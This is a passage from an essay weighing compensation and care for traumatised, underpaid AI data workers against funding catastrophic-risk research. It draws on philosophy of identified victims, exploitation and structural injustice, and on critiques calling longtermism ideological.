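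With these numbers, the safety measures become preferable to rescue at about 180 miners, or 1.8 expected lives. The square root is only an illustration, and a more sharply curved function would raise the threshold. The preference for rescue also weakens where everyone's chances are poor. If the other miners had only a 20% chance of survival, each added percentage point would be worth about twice as much to them, and the safety measures would be narrowly preferable. Stefánsson considers this an advantage, since a poor country whose people are generally at high risk has less reason to spend its health budget on a few patients in immediate danger.

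People who fund help for data workers face the same choice. Suppose a grant could either cure ten moderators who would otherwise stay ill, or pay for limits on exposure that cut 1,000 new workers' risk of PTSD from 20% to 18%, preventing 20 cases. Frick's comparison favours the ten moderators, Daniels would choose the limits, and the square root favours the limits by 11 to 10. Giving priority to known victims can therefore leave other data workers less protected, which is easy to miss when the only alternative under discussion is research on catastrophe.

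### Whether it matters who the victim is

Hare (2012), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, starts from the idea that many wrongs have a particular victim. Someone who ignores a call for help wrongs the person who sent it, but it is harder to say whom a mine owner wrongs by neglecting safety, especially if no fact determines which miner the measures would have saved. Stefánsson lists Hare among the philosophers who think there may be a moral reason to favour identified people, though Hare doesn't try to justify letting a greater number die for that reason. James (2013), in *When Helping the Victim Matters More Than Helping a Victim*, also defends the distinction between identified and statistical people against consequentialists, who think it has no rational basis.

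Michael Otsuka rejects the preference for identified victims. In *Risking Life and Limb*, he argues that a complaint against harm should weaken as the chance that someone will suffer it falls, rather than as the chance that a particular person will suffer it falls. If exactly one of the 100 miners is going to die, that death is certain, and it makes no difference that each miner's own risk is only 1%. The death is no less bad because the owner doesn't know who the victim will be. Otsuka extends the argument to cases in which the victim's identity is unknowable even in principle, because there is no fact about who would have died.

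This is a strong defence of next year's data workers, but it supports work on catastrophic risk less than it first seems to. When everybody would die together, the chance that someone dies is the same as the chance that any given person does. Curran draws on Otsuka's way of discounting in the ex post half of her argument and still finds each claim on the side of AI research negligible. Otsuka also says that uncertainty about the number of victims doesn't undermine the case for preventing the greatest expected harm. Grant B needs this further claim, which has nothing to do with knowing who the victims are.

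Stefánsson discusses a wartime example from the philosopher Nir Eyal that raises doubts about giving weight to concentrated risk. During the bombing of a British city, a power station worker notices a streetlamp that makes one house an easy target. Turning it off would be expensive and would only send the bombs to another house. The risk would be less concentrated, but just as many people would die. Stefánsson accepts that the worker has some reason to pay to turn it off, but admits that many readers will find this hard to believe.

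Concentration also depends on how the decision-maker groups people. *Future-oriented chance prioritarianism* (Żuradzki 2026) compares two age groups during a pandemic. People aged 55 to 64 catch the virus more often, so in the whole population their risk of death is slightly higher than that of people aged 65 to 74. Among those infected, the risk is 2.5% for the older group and 0.75% for the younger. Either group can therefore count as worse off. Similarly, data workers as a whole may look fairly safe while the minority who label graphic material are in serious danger.

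The date of the decision can matter just as much. Verweij imagines a health service that sets its budget for the coming period by comparing everyone's prospects. Patients who are already ill have strong claims, but people who will unexpectedly fall ill later face only a small risk when the service decides. Two patients with the same disease could therefore get different treatment because one fell ill a month earlier. A foundation that funded care only for moderators diagnosed before its annual meeting would similarly struggle to justify that choice to those diagnosed afterwards.

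### Publicity and secrecy

Verweij also warns against letting sympathy decide who gets help. A good-looking mother of two may attract more sympathy than an unemployed single patient with few friends who needs treatment just as much. If the rule of rescue rests on sympathy, it favors people whose suffering is easy to see and describe.

Data workers often do badly by that standard, because non-disclosure agreements and secretive clients keep them out of sight. Some are better documented than others: the Facebook moderators have a court case and medical diagnoses, while the labellers on the OpenAI project are known mainly through a few anonymous interviews. A funder looking for the best-documented victims would probably find the moderators first, even if some labellers were just as ill. This is an inference from the attention each group has attracted, since nobody has compared how much help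 they have received.

On some views, however, secrecy does not weaken the moral case. Stefánsson uses "identified" to mean identifiable in principle, and the labellers were identifiable because their employer had their names on its payroll. Frick's comparison depends on what each person stands to lose, and a worker with untreated trauma loses just as much when a contract keeps her silent. Critics can therefore give hidden workers full weight if they rely on these arguments, but not if they rely on the emotional force of a named victim.

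A funder can't pay to treat people it can't find, but it could pay unions and worker organisations to find them. That spending would score badly, at least in its first year, on any measure that counted only patients treated.

### Experiments on identifiable victims

Opponents of the rule of rescue often attribute it to a quirk of human sympathy, the identifiable victim effect. In *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) tested four possible causes: vividness, certainty, judging after the event rather than before, and the share of the endangered group that help could save. They found most support for the last. On this explanation, rescuing all 33 trapped miners appeals to people more than saving 33 of a region's 10,000 miners.

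Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tried to separate the effect of identifying a victim from the effect of other information people usually learn about them. In a laboratory game, some players lost money and others could compensate them. Those others gave more when the losers had already been chosen than when they had yet to be chosen. In a field study, people gave more towards a family's house when the charity had already selected the family, although they learned nothing about the family.

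In the best-known experiments, reported in *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people $5 to complete a survey and then invited them to donate some of it. In one experiment with 159 participants, those who saw a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and read her story gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14, and those who received both the story and the statistics gave $1.43. Teaching people about the bias reduced what they gave to the identified victim but did not increase what they gave to statistical victims.

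Later evidence is much weaker. In a 2016 meta-analysis of 41 estimates, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found an average correlation of 0.05 between identification and helping. Identification therefore accounts for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in helping, which is the square of the correlation. Maier and colleagues later repeated two of the 2007 experiments with 1,004 participants and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the replication as a failure, with an estimated effect of .000 and a 95% confidence interval with an upper limit of .003, or 0.3% of the variation. Participants in the new study made hypothetical donations instead of real ones, which may explain part of the difference.

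In *The "identified victim" effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) found that identification raised donations for a single victim but made essentially no difference for a group of eight. Other researchers repeated one of the experiments with 2,003 Americans and found no effect even for a single victim. Campaigners thus have little reason to expect that identifying injured data workers will greatly increase donations.

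These experiments don't settle the moral question. A strong preference for named victims might still be a mistake, and Frick's argument about what a decision-maker can justify to the trapped miner doesn't depend on people having that preference. A weak effect does make it harder to dismiss his argument as mere sympathy for a named victim. But the experiments mostly compare one pictured child with a description of many. They don't ask people to choose between someone facing near-certain death and a hundred people facing small risks, so they are little evidence of how people would judge the mine case.

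### Which properties count, and the reply about people alive now

For a utilitarian, none of the four properties matters in itself. Certainty matters because it raises the expected benefit of helping, and a known victim may take fewer resources to reach. Frick gives great weight to certainty, or more precisely to how much one person's prospects depend on the decision. Daniels uses concentrated risk only to break ties, while Stefánsson lets it outweigh a limited number of additional expected deaths. For Frick, Daniels and Stefánsson, a victim's name matters only because people who can be named in advance as victims usually face concentrated risk.

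Rethink Priorities gives weight to whether a person is alive now, but Curran's argument does not. People who have already been harmed have stronger claims if they are still badly off. Past harm may also give them a claim to repair, depending on who caused it.

Defenders of work on catastrophic risk can therefore reply that this work also benefits identified, present people. Rethink Priorities asks readers to imagine a desperately poor person whose child may die because money was shifted towards extinction risk, and to imagine justifying that shift to her. A funder could truthfully tell her that a catastrophe would kill her and her child too. The reply defeats any argument based only on the victims being alive or known. It is less persuasive as a justification to her, because Grant B would add about two minutes to her child's expected life.

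The two groups do differ in how concentrated their risk is, but this is unlikely to reverse the ranking unless critics also restrict adding benefits across people. Suppose Grant A's 200 workers have no chance of recovery without treatment, and Stefánsson's square root applies to recovery as well as survival, which he finds plausible for severe illness. Grant A's score rises from 500 years to about 707 because the workers start with no chance of recovery. Grant B's falls from 32,000 to about 16,900 because each person already has a 90% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Grant B still leads by about 24 to 1, down from 64 to 1.

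A steeper curve of the same kind could make the two grants tie, but only by making tiny chances absurdly valuable. Giving a doomed person a one-in-a-million chance of survival would have to be worth about two-thirds as much as saving that person for certain.

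## What is owed to workers whose labour others profit from

A company that owes its cleaners a month's wages must pay them even if a malaria charity would do more good with the money. The cleaners have earned it, so it isn't the company's to give away. Some critics of ranking AI harms by total expected impact apply the same reasoning to the trauma and underpayment of data workers. They argue that identifiable firms caused these harms and profited from the work, so those firms should cover treatment and fair pay as part of the cost of building an AI system. On this view, the workers should not have to compete with other causes for a donor's spare $1 million.

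Whether the comparison with unpaid wages holds depends on why anyone owes the workers anything. Someone may owe them for harming them, exploiting them, benefiting from an injustice to them, or helping to sustain an unjust social structure. Each of these grounds depends on different facts and creates a different obligation.

### Harming and failing to help

Most people think it is worse to injure a stranger than to fail to help one. In *"Assisting" the Global Poor*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge uses this difference to argue that people in rich countries owe the world's poor more than charity. They benefit, he argues, from a global economic order that foreseeably and avoidably causes widespread misery, and to that extent they are violating a duty not to harm. He concludes that they must reduce the harm they will cause and compensate for the harm they do cause.

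Pogge limits this conclusion in two ways. In *The international significance of human rights* (2000), the duty holds only if feasible reforms would significantly improve respect for human rights. In *Severe Poverty as a Violation of Negative Duties* (2005), he holds present citizens responsible only for the recent design of the global order. A complaint about AI labour fits within both limits because it concerns contracts that companies signed in the past few years and could have written differently.

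Trauma among data workers is a simpler case than global poverty. A claim against the firm requires that the work made someone ill who would otherwise have stayed well, that the firm could have foreseen this, and that it could have prevented it at a reasonable cost. Foreseeability is hard to deny when the job is to read descriptions of torture, and shorter exposure and accessible counselling are obvious precautions. The hardest condition to prove for any one worker is that the job caused the illness. If it did, she may well be worse off than if she had never taken the job, even counting her wages.

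The employer has the most direct duty because it sets the targets and decides who may see a counsellor. The client shares the duty because it chooses the material, the price and the deadline. Both owe protection to people now doing the work, and treatment and compensation to those the work has made ill. If a foundation pays for therapy, the worker may recover, but the company still owes the cost, and the foundation could fairly ask it for reimbursement.

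Pogge would extend responsibility much further, to ordinary citizens of rich countries. This is harder to defend, since a government can violate a duty without every citizen doing so. Someone who opposed a policy or had no influence over it may have harmed nobody. The duty not to harm also doesn't easily cover low pay. A labeller who earns $1.50 an hour, and whose next best job paid $1, is better off with the work unless it makes her ill.

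### Exploitation and the non-worseness claim

Most philosophers use "exploitation" to mean taking unfair advantage of someone, and the victim may still gain. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is better off than if the seller had walked past, but worse off than if the seller had charged a fair price.

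Employers have a powerful answer to this charge. Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Exploitation* (1996) shaped the modern debate, called it the non-worseness claim, though he doubted it himself. It holds that dealing with someone can't be morally worse than leaving them alone, provided that the first party has a right not to deal, both sides consent and gain, and the deal harms nobody else. If OpenAI had hired labellers in California instead, few people would have accused it of wronging Kenyans. By hiring through Sama in Nairobi, it gave some Kenyans work that they preferred to their alternatives, and it is hard to see how that treated them worse than not hiring them.

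The libertarian philosopher Matt Zwolinski is inclined to accept the claim. In *Which is Worse*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he considers a counterexample from Wertheimer. Someone who is free not to marry a partner offers marriage only on unfair terms about money, childcare and housework. The partner prefers this to not marrying, yet making the offer seems worse than not marrying at all. Zwolinski suspects that the example depends on something special about close relationships that doesn't apply to business. He adds that if exploitation is no worse than neglect, that may mean neglect is worse than most people think.

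Zwolinski's defence doesn't cover firms that helped make the workers vulnerable, for example by colluding with a government to shut down unions. If Teleperformance's subsidiary obstructed unions and left migrant workers without legal status, as its accusers allege, it could not use this defence.

Brian Berkey, a philosopher of business ethics, sets out the puzzle in an essay for the magazine Noema as three claims that can't all be true:

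- Sweatshops wrongfully exploit their workers.
- Companies have no duty to employ the global poor.
- The non-worseness claim is correct.

Libertarians usually reject the first claim, most other philosophers reject the third, and Berkey rejects the second. He imagines a man who will throw a life preserver to a drowning woman only if she promises him $100,000. She agrees and is better off, but he still wrongs her, because he had no right to let her drown. Berkey thinks wealthy companies often have no right to pass over the global poor either. These companies can help at modest cost, the people they would hire are much worse off than workers at home, and the companies typically benefit from the injustices that keep those people poor.

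On Berkey's view, OpenAI should have hired in a poor country and paid more, and it could not have escaped criticism by hiring in California instead. This would benefit workers in Nairobi, who suffered when clients left Sama. But the view relies on a duty to employ strangers that few people accept, and it might favour hiring in countries poorer than Kenya.

Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, argues that companies can exploit workers even if they were free not to hire them. If A bakes a cake alone, B can't complain about the size of the slice A gives her. But if A supplies the oven and ingredients and B the skill, the cake belongs to both of them. A may choose whom to bake with, but not how much the other baker gets. Kates thinks defenders of the non-worseness claim wrongly treat wages as a slice of the first cake, a gift the employer can make as small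 as he likes. In Kates's view, workers have a claim to a share of what they helped produce, in proportion to their contribution.

As an invented example, suppose an hour of labelling is worth $12.50 to everyone who profits from it, supervision, offices and taxes cost $6, and the labeller could earn $1 elsewhere. Working together then creates a gain of $5.50 an hour. At a wage of $1.50, the labeller gets 50 cents of that gain, or 9%. An equal split would mean a wage of $3.75, and a one-quarter share would mean about $2.38.

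Kates doesn't settle which split is fair, and this is the main weakness of his account. The labeller can say there would be no labels without her, while the employer can say that many other applicants would have done the job. A long supply chain makes a fair split even harder to determine, because the gain to be divided might be the contractor's margin or the rise in the developer's value, to which engineers and investors also contributed.

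Kates argues that factory workers have a claim to the proceeds because they helped make the product, and that farm workers have no such claim, even if they are poorer and would benefit more from the extra pay. This answers the objection that someone else would gain more from the money, which is also the effective altruist's reason for not funding help for data workers. Kates allows that other moral considerations can sometimes outweigh the factory workers' claim.

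Zwolinski and the economist Benjamin Powell reply that workers can waive fair pay to get the job. Kates thinks they usually can't, because each person who accepts less weakens the position of others holding out for a fair wage. This effect would be small if employers were short of staff, but many young people in Nairobi are looking for work.

But rejecting the non-worseness claim doesn't defeat every defence of low pay. Richard points out in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* that such defences also rely on Wertheimer's account of a fair price. On that account, a wage is fair if it is close to what the two sides would have agreed in a perfectly competitive market, where nobody could exploit a monopoly or hide information. When many people compete for few jobs, that wage might still be very low, as Kates acknowledges. But an employer who hides the nature of the work is much less likely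 to pass Wertheimer's test.

### What consent to graphic work requires

The non-worseness claim protects employers only if their workers consent and gain. *The Exploitation of Work* (2016) explains voluntary acceptance as acceptance without force, coercion or deception. Berkey's version of the puzzle also requires workers to have adequate knowledge of what the job involves. Daniel Motaung, the first moderator to sue Meta and Sama, said the job adverts had not mentioned graphic content. If he had no other warning before he accepted, even a libertarian who thinks any informed bargain is fair can agree that he had a complaint.

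Hiding the risk also makes it harder to show that the worker gained. Zwolinski reasons that people would not take sweatshop jobs unless they expected to be better off, but their choice is good evidence of a gain only if they know what they are accepting. Suppose a year of labelling graphic text pays $1,200 more than the next best job, and that lasting trauma would be as bad for the worker as losing $10,000. The job is worth taking only if the chance of trauma is below 12%, the point at which the expected loss equals the extra $1,200. Nobody knows the true chance, so neither the worker nor the company can be confident that she gains.

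Consent therefore requires more than a line in the contract about sensitive material. Applicants need to be told honestly what they will see, for how many hours a day, and what the employer knows about illness among previous workers. Few people can predict how they will react, so workers also need to be able to stop later without losing their income. Non-disclosure agreements make informed consent harder, because they discourage the people who know the job best from warning applicants.

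Philosophers disagree about what would still be wrong if a company disclosed everything. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* holds that consent is probably valid in many standard cases of exploitation, and that those cases are not wrong if valid consent makes a deal permissible. Kates considers consent necessary but not sufficient, because workers who would go hungry without the job can't hold out for better terms. Landstrom argues that people who benefit from structural injustice have a duty not to put its victims in "oppressive double binds", choices that constrain them and help to maintain the injustice. Sama's $70 monthly bonus for explicit content might be an example, since workers had to choose between exposure to that content and earning much less. But if every hard choice caused by poverty is a double bind, most jobs in poor countries will involve one.

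Workers who fully consent to a risk have not consented to their employer's carelessness. A miner who knowingly accepts the danger of a rockfall can still complain if the owner leaves out the roof supports. Similarly, data workers who knew exactly what they would read could complain about targets that left them no time to see a counsellor.

### Benefiting from injustice

People can owe something without having harmed or exploited anyone. A woman who learns that her late father bought a stolen painting should give it back, though she did nothing wrong. Berkey applies a similar idea to unjust institutions in *Effective Altruism, Global Justice, and Individual Obligations*. Part of what affluent people own came to them through a global economy that unfairly disadvantages others. Berkey argues that they are not morally entitled to that part, and so can't object to giving it up.

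On this view, people who benefit from AI owe data workers something only if they gained because the workers suffered an injustice, and they owe no more than they gained. Paying OpenAI's labellers an extra $5 an hour would have cost $80,000, or eight cents each if divided among even one million ChatGPT users. A shareholder might owe far more, though only for the part of the gain that came from underpaying or injuring workers. Profiting after an injustice isn't enough to create a debt. Zwolinski gives the example of a contractor who charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist has burned down. The contractor hasn't exploited the owner, and few people would expect him to return his profit.

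Berkey thinks people who have profited from unjust structures should send the money wherever it does the most good. He notes that another philosopher, Paul Woodruff, thinks they often have to direct it elsewhere. The example of a stolen painting supports Woodruff, since the painting should go back to its owner rather than to whoever would benefit most from it. Berkey's view is more convincing when nobody can trace the victims, as with the share of a London salary that is due to unfair trade rules. Underpaid labellers are more like the painting's owner, because their employer can trace them.

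### Shared responsibility for unjust structures

Some injustices have no single culprit. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young describes a single mother who faces homelessness although her landlord, her employer and the local developers have all followed accepted rules. Young argues that everyone whose ordinary actions help sustain an unjust structure shares responsibility for changing it. This responsibility concerns the future and carries no blame. People meet it by organising with others, and those with more power or privilege should do more.

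Sharma's master's thesis, *Moral Responsibility and AI Extractivism* (2025), applies Young's account to AI supply chains, as revised by Maeve McKeown to put more weight on power. Sharma considers the harm done by mining minerals for AI an avoidable injustice, because years of reporting have made it foreseeable. Sharma considers labour exploitation worse, a deliberate injustice, because powerful companies maintain the arrangements they profit from. Sharma therefore holds multinational corporations morally responsible and ordinary individuals only politically responsible.

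"Deliberate" is a stronger word than the public evidence supports. Companies choose their contractors and could insist on better pay. But hiring people where wages are low isn't the same as acting to keep wages low, and no AI developer controls unemployment in Kenya. Sharma's conclusion about power is better supported, since a large client can change the terms of its own contracts without waiting for anyone else.

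In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, Sahebi and Formosa (2025) start from the workers' lives rather than the companies' conduct. They use the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, in which the test is whether people reach a decent threshold in what they are able to do and be. Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes bodily health, emotions and control over one's environment. Sahebi and Formosa argue that AI makes these thresholds harder to reach in low- and middle-income countries, through mining, low pay and trauma as well as harmful uses of the finished systems. Nussbaum also holds that multinational corporations are responsible for promoting capabilities wherever they operate, so a developer might owe something in Nairobi even if its contract there were fair.

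A threshold covers everyone below it, so a farmer in worse health than a labeller has at least as strong a claim to reach it, even if AI has never affected the farmer's life. The capabilities approach can explain why trauma and poverty are matters of justice, but it must be combined with one of the other grounds to explain why data workers should come first.

### From developers to unconnected donors

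The four grounds apply unevenly to the people who might owe data workers something.

| | Main grounds | What they owe |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Harm and exploitation | Safe conditions, fair pay, treatment and compensation |
| Developers' customers | Benefit and shared structures | Prices that cover fair labour, and pressure on developers |
| Safety researchers who commission labels | Harm and exploitation | The same as developers |
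| Safety researchers who reuse existing labels | Benefit | Openness about who made the labels, and fair terms for any new ones |
| Unconnected donors | Shared structures at most | Nothing to these workers in particular |

A developer that chose the material and negotiated the price has a weak moral defence if it argues, as Meta has in Kenya, that the contractor was the real employer, though the argument may matter in court. If the contractor closes, as Sama is doing, the developer may be the only party left that can pay. Spending on treatment leaves less money for safety research, but that does not excuse a developer from paying. Spending on chips also leaves less, and no developer would refuse to pay a chip supplier for that reason.

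Customers are further from the harm and usually can't tell which workers contributed to the product they use. A large business customer can demand audits or ask which contractors a developer uses, but an individual subscriber can do little alone. Young's account therefore describes the subscriber's responsibility better than the idea that each subscriber personally owes workers a few cents.

Safety researchers are a hard case for both sides, because companies commission some of the most distressing labelling to make AI safer. A team that orders thousands of descriptions of abuse to train a filter owes the labellers what any other client would, even if its purpose is good. An academic who downloads a finished dataset, by contrast, does not expose labellers to any more distressing material.

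Paying workers what they are owed need not change researchers' priorities. Suppose Grant B required 10,000 hours of labelling graphic material. Paying the labellers an extra $5 an hour would cost $50,000, or 5% of the $1 million grant. If the benefit fell in proportion, Grant B would protect 30,400 healthy years instead of 32,000, still about 61 times as many as Grant A.

A donor with no connection to a company hasn't harmed or underpaid its data workers, and doesn't inherit the company's debt to them when it refuses to pay. The workers' needs still count, alongside those of everyone else the donor could help. The argument is weakest for such donors because its remaining basis, shared responsibility for unjust structures, doesn't specify how much they owe or to whom.

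More donors are connected to these workers than this suggests, though. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, which supports a great deal of AI safety work, are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune comes largely from Moskovitz's part in founding Facebook. Moskovitz left the company in 2008, long before Sama moderated its content in Nairobi, so any duty to the moderators would arise from benefiting from their mistreatment rather than causing it. That duty would extend only to whatever gains came from the mistreatment.

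### Whether a debt can wait

Rethink Priorities describes a case, Window/Agony, in which Bill has thrown a rock through Ann's window out of malice and can now either repair it or save Carl, a stranger, from a slow and agonising death. Bill owes Ann the repair, but he should save Carl, and Ann would probably be wrong to insist on her claim. Rethink Priorities then applies the same reasoning to reparations for slavery in the United States, where it still isn't clear that any living recipient has a stronger claim than a child who will die of malaria without help.

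This shows that debts of justice do not always come first. A developer that could prevent an imminent catastrophe only by delaying its payments to injured workers should delay them. But Bill still owes Ann a window once Carl is safe. He also has to choose between them, whereas a large developer can normally pay for treatment and fund safety research at the same time.

The stakes also differ. Ann has lost a window, while a moderator with untreated PTSD may have lost years of health. Carl will certainly die without Bill's help. If Carl were replaced by the 8 billion people who would each gain two minutes from Grant B, a contractualist of the kind Rethink Priorities describes might well tell Bill to repair the window. Window/Agony therefore supports rescuing people in desperate need more than work on catastrophic risk.

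### Charity, justice and institutions

Berkey also defends effective altruism by arguing that effective giving can itself be a response to injustice. Under nearly every theory of global justice, people are entitled to the resources they need for food, shelter and basic health care. Berkey thinks this requirement concerns outcomes, so the world becomes less unjust whenever more people can meet their basic needs, even if no institution changes. He cites an estimate that the best charities save a life for roughly $3,500 to $5,500. He adds that effective altruists who take injustice seriously must say that people who benefit from injustice are obliged to give. William MacAskill defines the movement as a project that people may take up or not, which leaves out that obligation.

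This is a good answer to critics who dismiss bed nets as a distraction from justice. It gives less support to Grant B, since nobody goes without food or medicine today for lack of research on catastrophic risk. It may not favour Grant A either. Sama's lowest Kenyan salary is about $238 a month, or nearly $2 a day for each member of a family of four, even before adjusting for Kenya's lower prices. That is just above the $1.90 a day that Berkey uses to define severe poverty, and many people live on less.

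Berkey's argument also does not cancel the developers' debts. To show that a duty can concern an outcome without being utilitarian, he gives the example of a promise to collect a friend from the airport. The required outcome is that the person who made the promise is there, so if a stranger gives the friend a lift, the friend gets home but the promise is still broken. A developer's debt to injured workers is similar, because it matters who pays as well as whether the workers recover.

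Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, replies to critics who want donors to attack the institutional causes of suffering. Freiman imagines hundreds of children drowning in a huge lake while the community builds a fence to keep others out. The fence has either more than enough builders or far too few, so one more would make no difference. A volunteer who could save several children as a lifeguard should do that, even though the fence matters more overall. Freiman thinks that, for most individuals, political action is like working on the fence and effective charity is like working as a lifeguard.

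Freiman says he is defending an account of beneficence, the duty to benefit others, and sets aside promises and complicity in injustice. His lake example therefore doesn't show what a company would owe the children if it had pushed them in. His advice is for people such as donors with no connection to data workers, whose debt to those workers was already doubtful.

Even as advice to donors, Freiman's argument is hard to reconcile with the case for Grant B. Freiman treats one person's vote as inconsequential because it will almost certainly not decide an election, but Grant B will almost certainly not prevent a catastrophe either. Its defenders justify it by multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous benefit, so they have to allow campaigners for better institutions to do the same.

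Some projects are also small enough for a few donors to fund in full. Freiman accepts that political reform can sometimes be the best use of money, and suggests a way to fund projects that need many contributors. Donors might each pledge $5,000 to a campaign that needs $10 million. If the pledges fall short, each donor gets the money back with a $200 bonus. Data workers who wanted to bring a lawsuit or organise a union would need much less than $10 million, and could raise it this way.

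A successful campaign for workers' rights could still hurt some of the people it was meant to help. Danaher (2016), in *Justice-Related Objections to Effective Altruism*, discusses a case from the political theorist Iason Gabriel in which a donor can fund such a campaign in dangerous factories. The campaign would make the work safer but leave fewer jobs for people trying to escape poverty. A campaign for data workers runs the same risk if the client can leave. Requiring clients to pay for treatment and severance before they go would reduce that risk and place the cost on the companies that most clearly owe the workers.

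## Whether longtermist priorities are neutral or ideological

A debt to workers gives them a claim on the company that owes it, but it doesn't change how an unconnected donor should rank causes. Other critics object to the ranking itself. They argue that placing catastrophic risk far above harm to data workers looks like neutral arithmetic but reflects the outlook and serves the interests of a particular group.

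"Ideology" can mean any set of political ideas, and in that sense everybody in this dispute has one. The charge depends on a critical sense of the word. In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), the philosopher Raymond Geuss explained that critics call beliefs ideological because of where the beliefs came from, because they help to keep an unjust arrangement in place, or because they are faulty as knowledge. Critics of AI priorities make all of these complaints and add one about results:

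- Origin: the ideas behind the ranking descend from eugenics.
- Function: the ranking serves AI companies and rich donors.
- Knowledge: it counts only what analysts can quantify, and leaves out the point of view of the people affected.
- Effect: it draws attention, research and money away from present harms.

Each of these claims could be true without the others, and none follows just because the calculation involves value judgements. Somebody has to decide what counts as good, whether to include future people and whose estimates of risk to trust, so the results are never neutral. But a hospital that treats its sickest patients first also makes a value judgement, and few people would call that ideological.

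### Descent from eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres made the claim about origins in *The TESCREAL bundle*, a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they had coined the acronym while Torres was curating a series on eugenics for that site. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Supporters of the first four look forward to technology transforming human beings or carrying intelligence into space. Rationalism here means an online community devoted to better reasoning, many of whose members worry about AI.

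Their argument begins with the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who ranked people by supposed intelligence and tried to control who had children. A second wave later replaced state control with new technology and individual choice, and transhumanism developed alongside it. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. The other movements then shared ideas, members and donors with transhumanism, as well as the hope of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people at most mental tasks. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by Gebru's institute, DAIR, concludes that racism, classism and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its talk of safety helps it evade accountability.

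The history is partly sound, but two movements' shared ancestry doesn't show what their members now believe, so the conclusion about present attitudes needs its own evidence. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in the magazine Asterisk, the writer Ozy Brennan questions whether the label is informative. It covers both people who want to build AGI as fast as possible and people who want to stop anyone building it. Torres answers that the two camps have nearly identical visions of the future. That may be true of their hopes for the distant future, but they would give opposite advice to a government deciding whether to allow the next large training run.

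A bad origin doesn't make a view false. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed much of the mathematics of correlation to support eugenics, and researchers now use it to expose racial bias in medical software. An origin matters if the view still depends partly on a discredited premise, or if people hold the view only because of a cause unrelated to its truth.

The case for Grant B doesn't rely on any premise about heredity or human worth. It counts a year of anyone's life equally, and it ranks Grant B above Grant A even without counting future people. Its 10% chance of catastrophe is more open to challenge, since many arguments for such figures assume that greater intelligence brings greater power. Someone who doubts that intelligence is one measurable quantity could reasonably lower the estimate, but their reasons wouldn't depend on who first proposed measuring intelligence.

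A more troubling feature of longtermism is that it can favour people in richer countries. In a 2013 dissertation, the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries innovate more and their workers produce more. Gebru and Torres object to longtermism partly for this reason. A longtermist can answer that all lives are equally valuable in themselves and only the side effects of saving them differ. This is consistent, but the resulting policy would still send help to people because they were more economically useful. The objection applies to rankings that depend on effects in the far future, not to concern about catastrophe as such.

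Gebru and Torres also have an argument that doesn't depend on eugenics. In the abstract of their paper, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose against standards for that purpose, but nobody can properly test something as undefined as AGI for safety. If they are right, companies shouldn't be trying to build it. Many people who fear extinction also want companies to stop trying to build AGI.

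### Whose interests the ranking serves

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan made the claim about function in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), an early review of William MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*. She reports that much of the talk at a 2015 conference of effective altruists at Google's headquarters was about threats to human survival. One calculation assumes a 1% chance that 10⁵² people will live in the future. Lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then save 10³⁰ lives in expectation. Srinivasan was not surprised that such calculations appealed to people in Silicon Valley, since they gave work on computers overwhelming humanitarian importance. The donors she names include Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn.

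In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), the philosopher Alice Crary argues that effective altruism owes its success less to the merits of its moral theory than to its compatibility with political and economic institutions that cause some of the harms it addresses. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* more bluntly calls longtermism "billionaire politics". *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), a survey of the quarrel between AI ethics and AI alignment, quotes a critic who thinks elites focus on extinction because they are unlikely to suffer harm from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first".

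The charge that longtermist priorities are ideological combines two claims, that the ranking benefits companies and donors and that it has spread because it benefits them. Umbrella sellers profit from forecasts of rain, but the forecasts may still be accurate, and most people believe them for other reasons. Critics therefore have to support the second claim as well as the first.

The critics have some evidence. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and Dustin Moskovitz took part, so two major funders of work on AI risk have invested in an AI company. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* points to a reported agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can make $100 billion in profits, which suggests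 that grand talk about AGI can easily serve a commercial purpose.

Companies also decide for themselves which dangers should make them stop. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) note that the published safety frameworks of leading developers converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no trigger for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover discriminatory harm. A developer could fully comply with a typical framework without raising data workers' pay.

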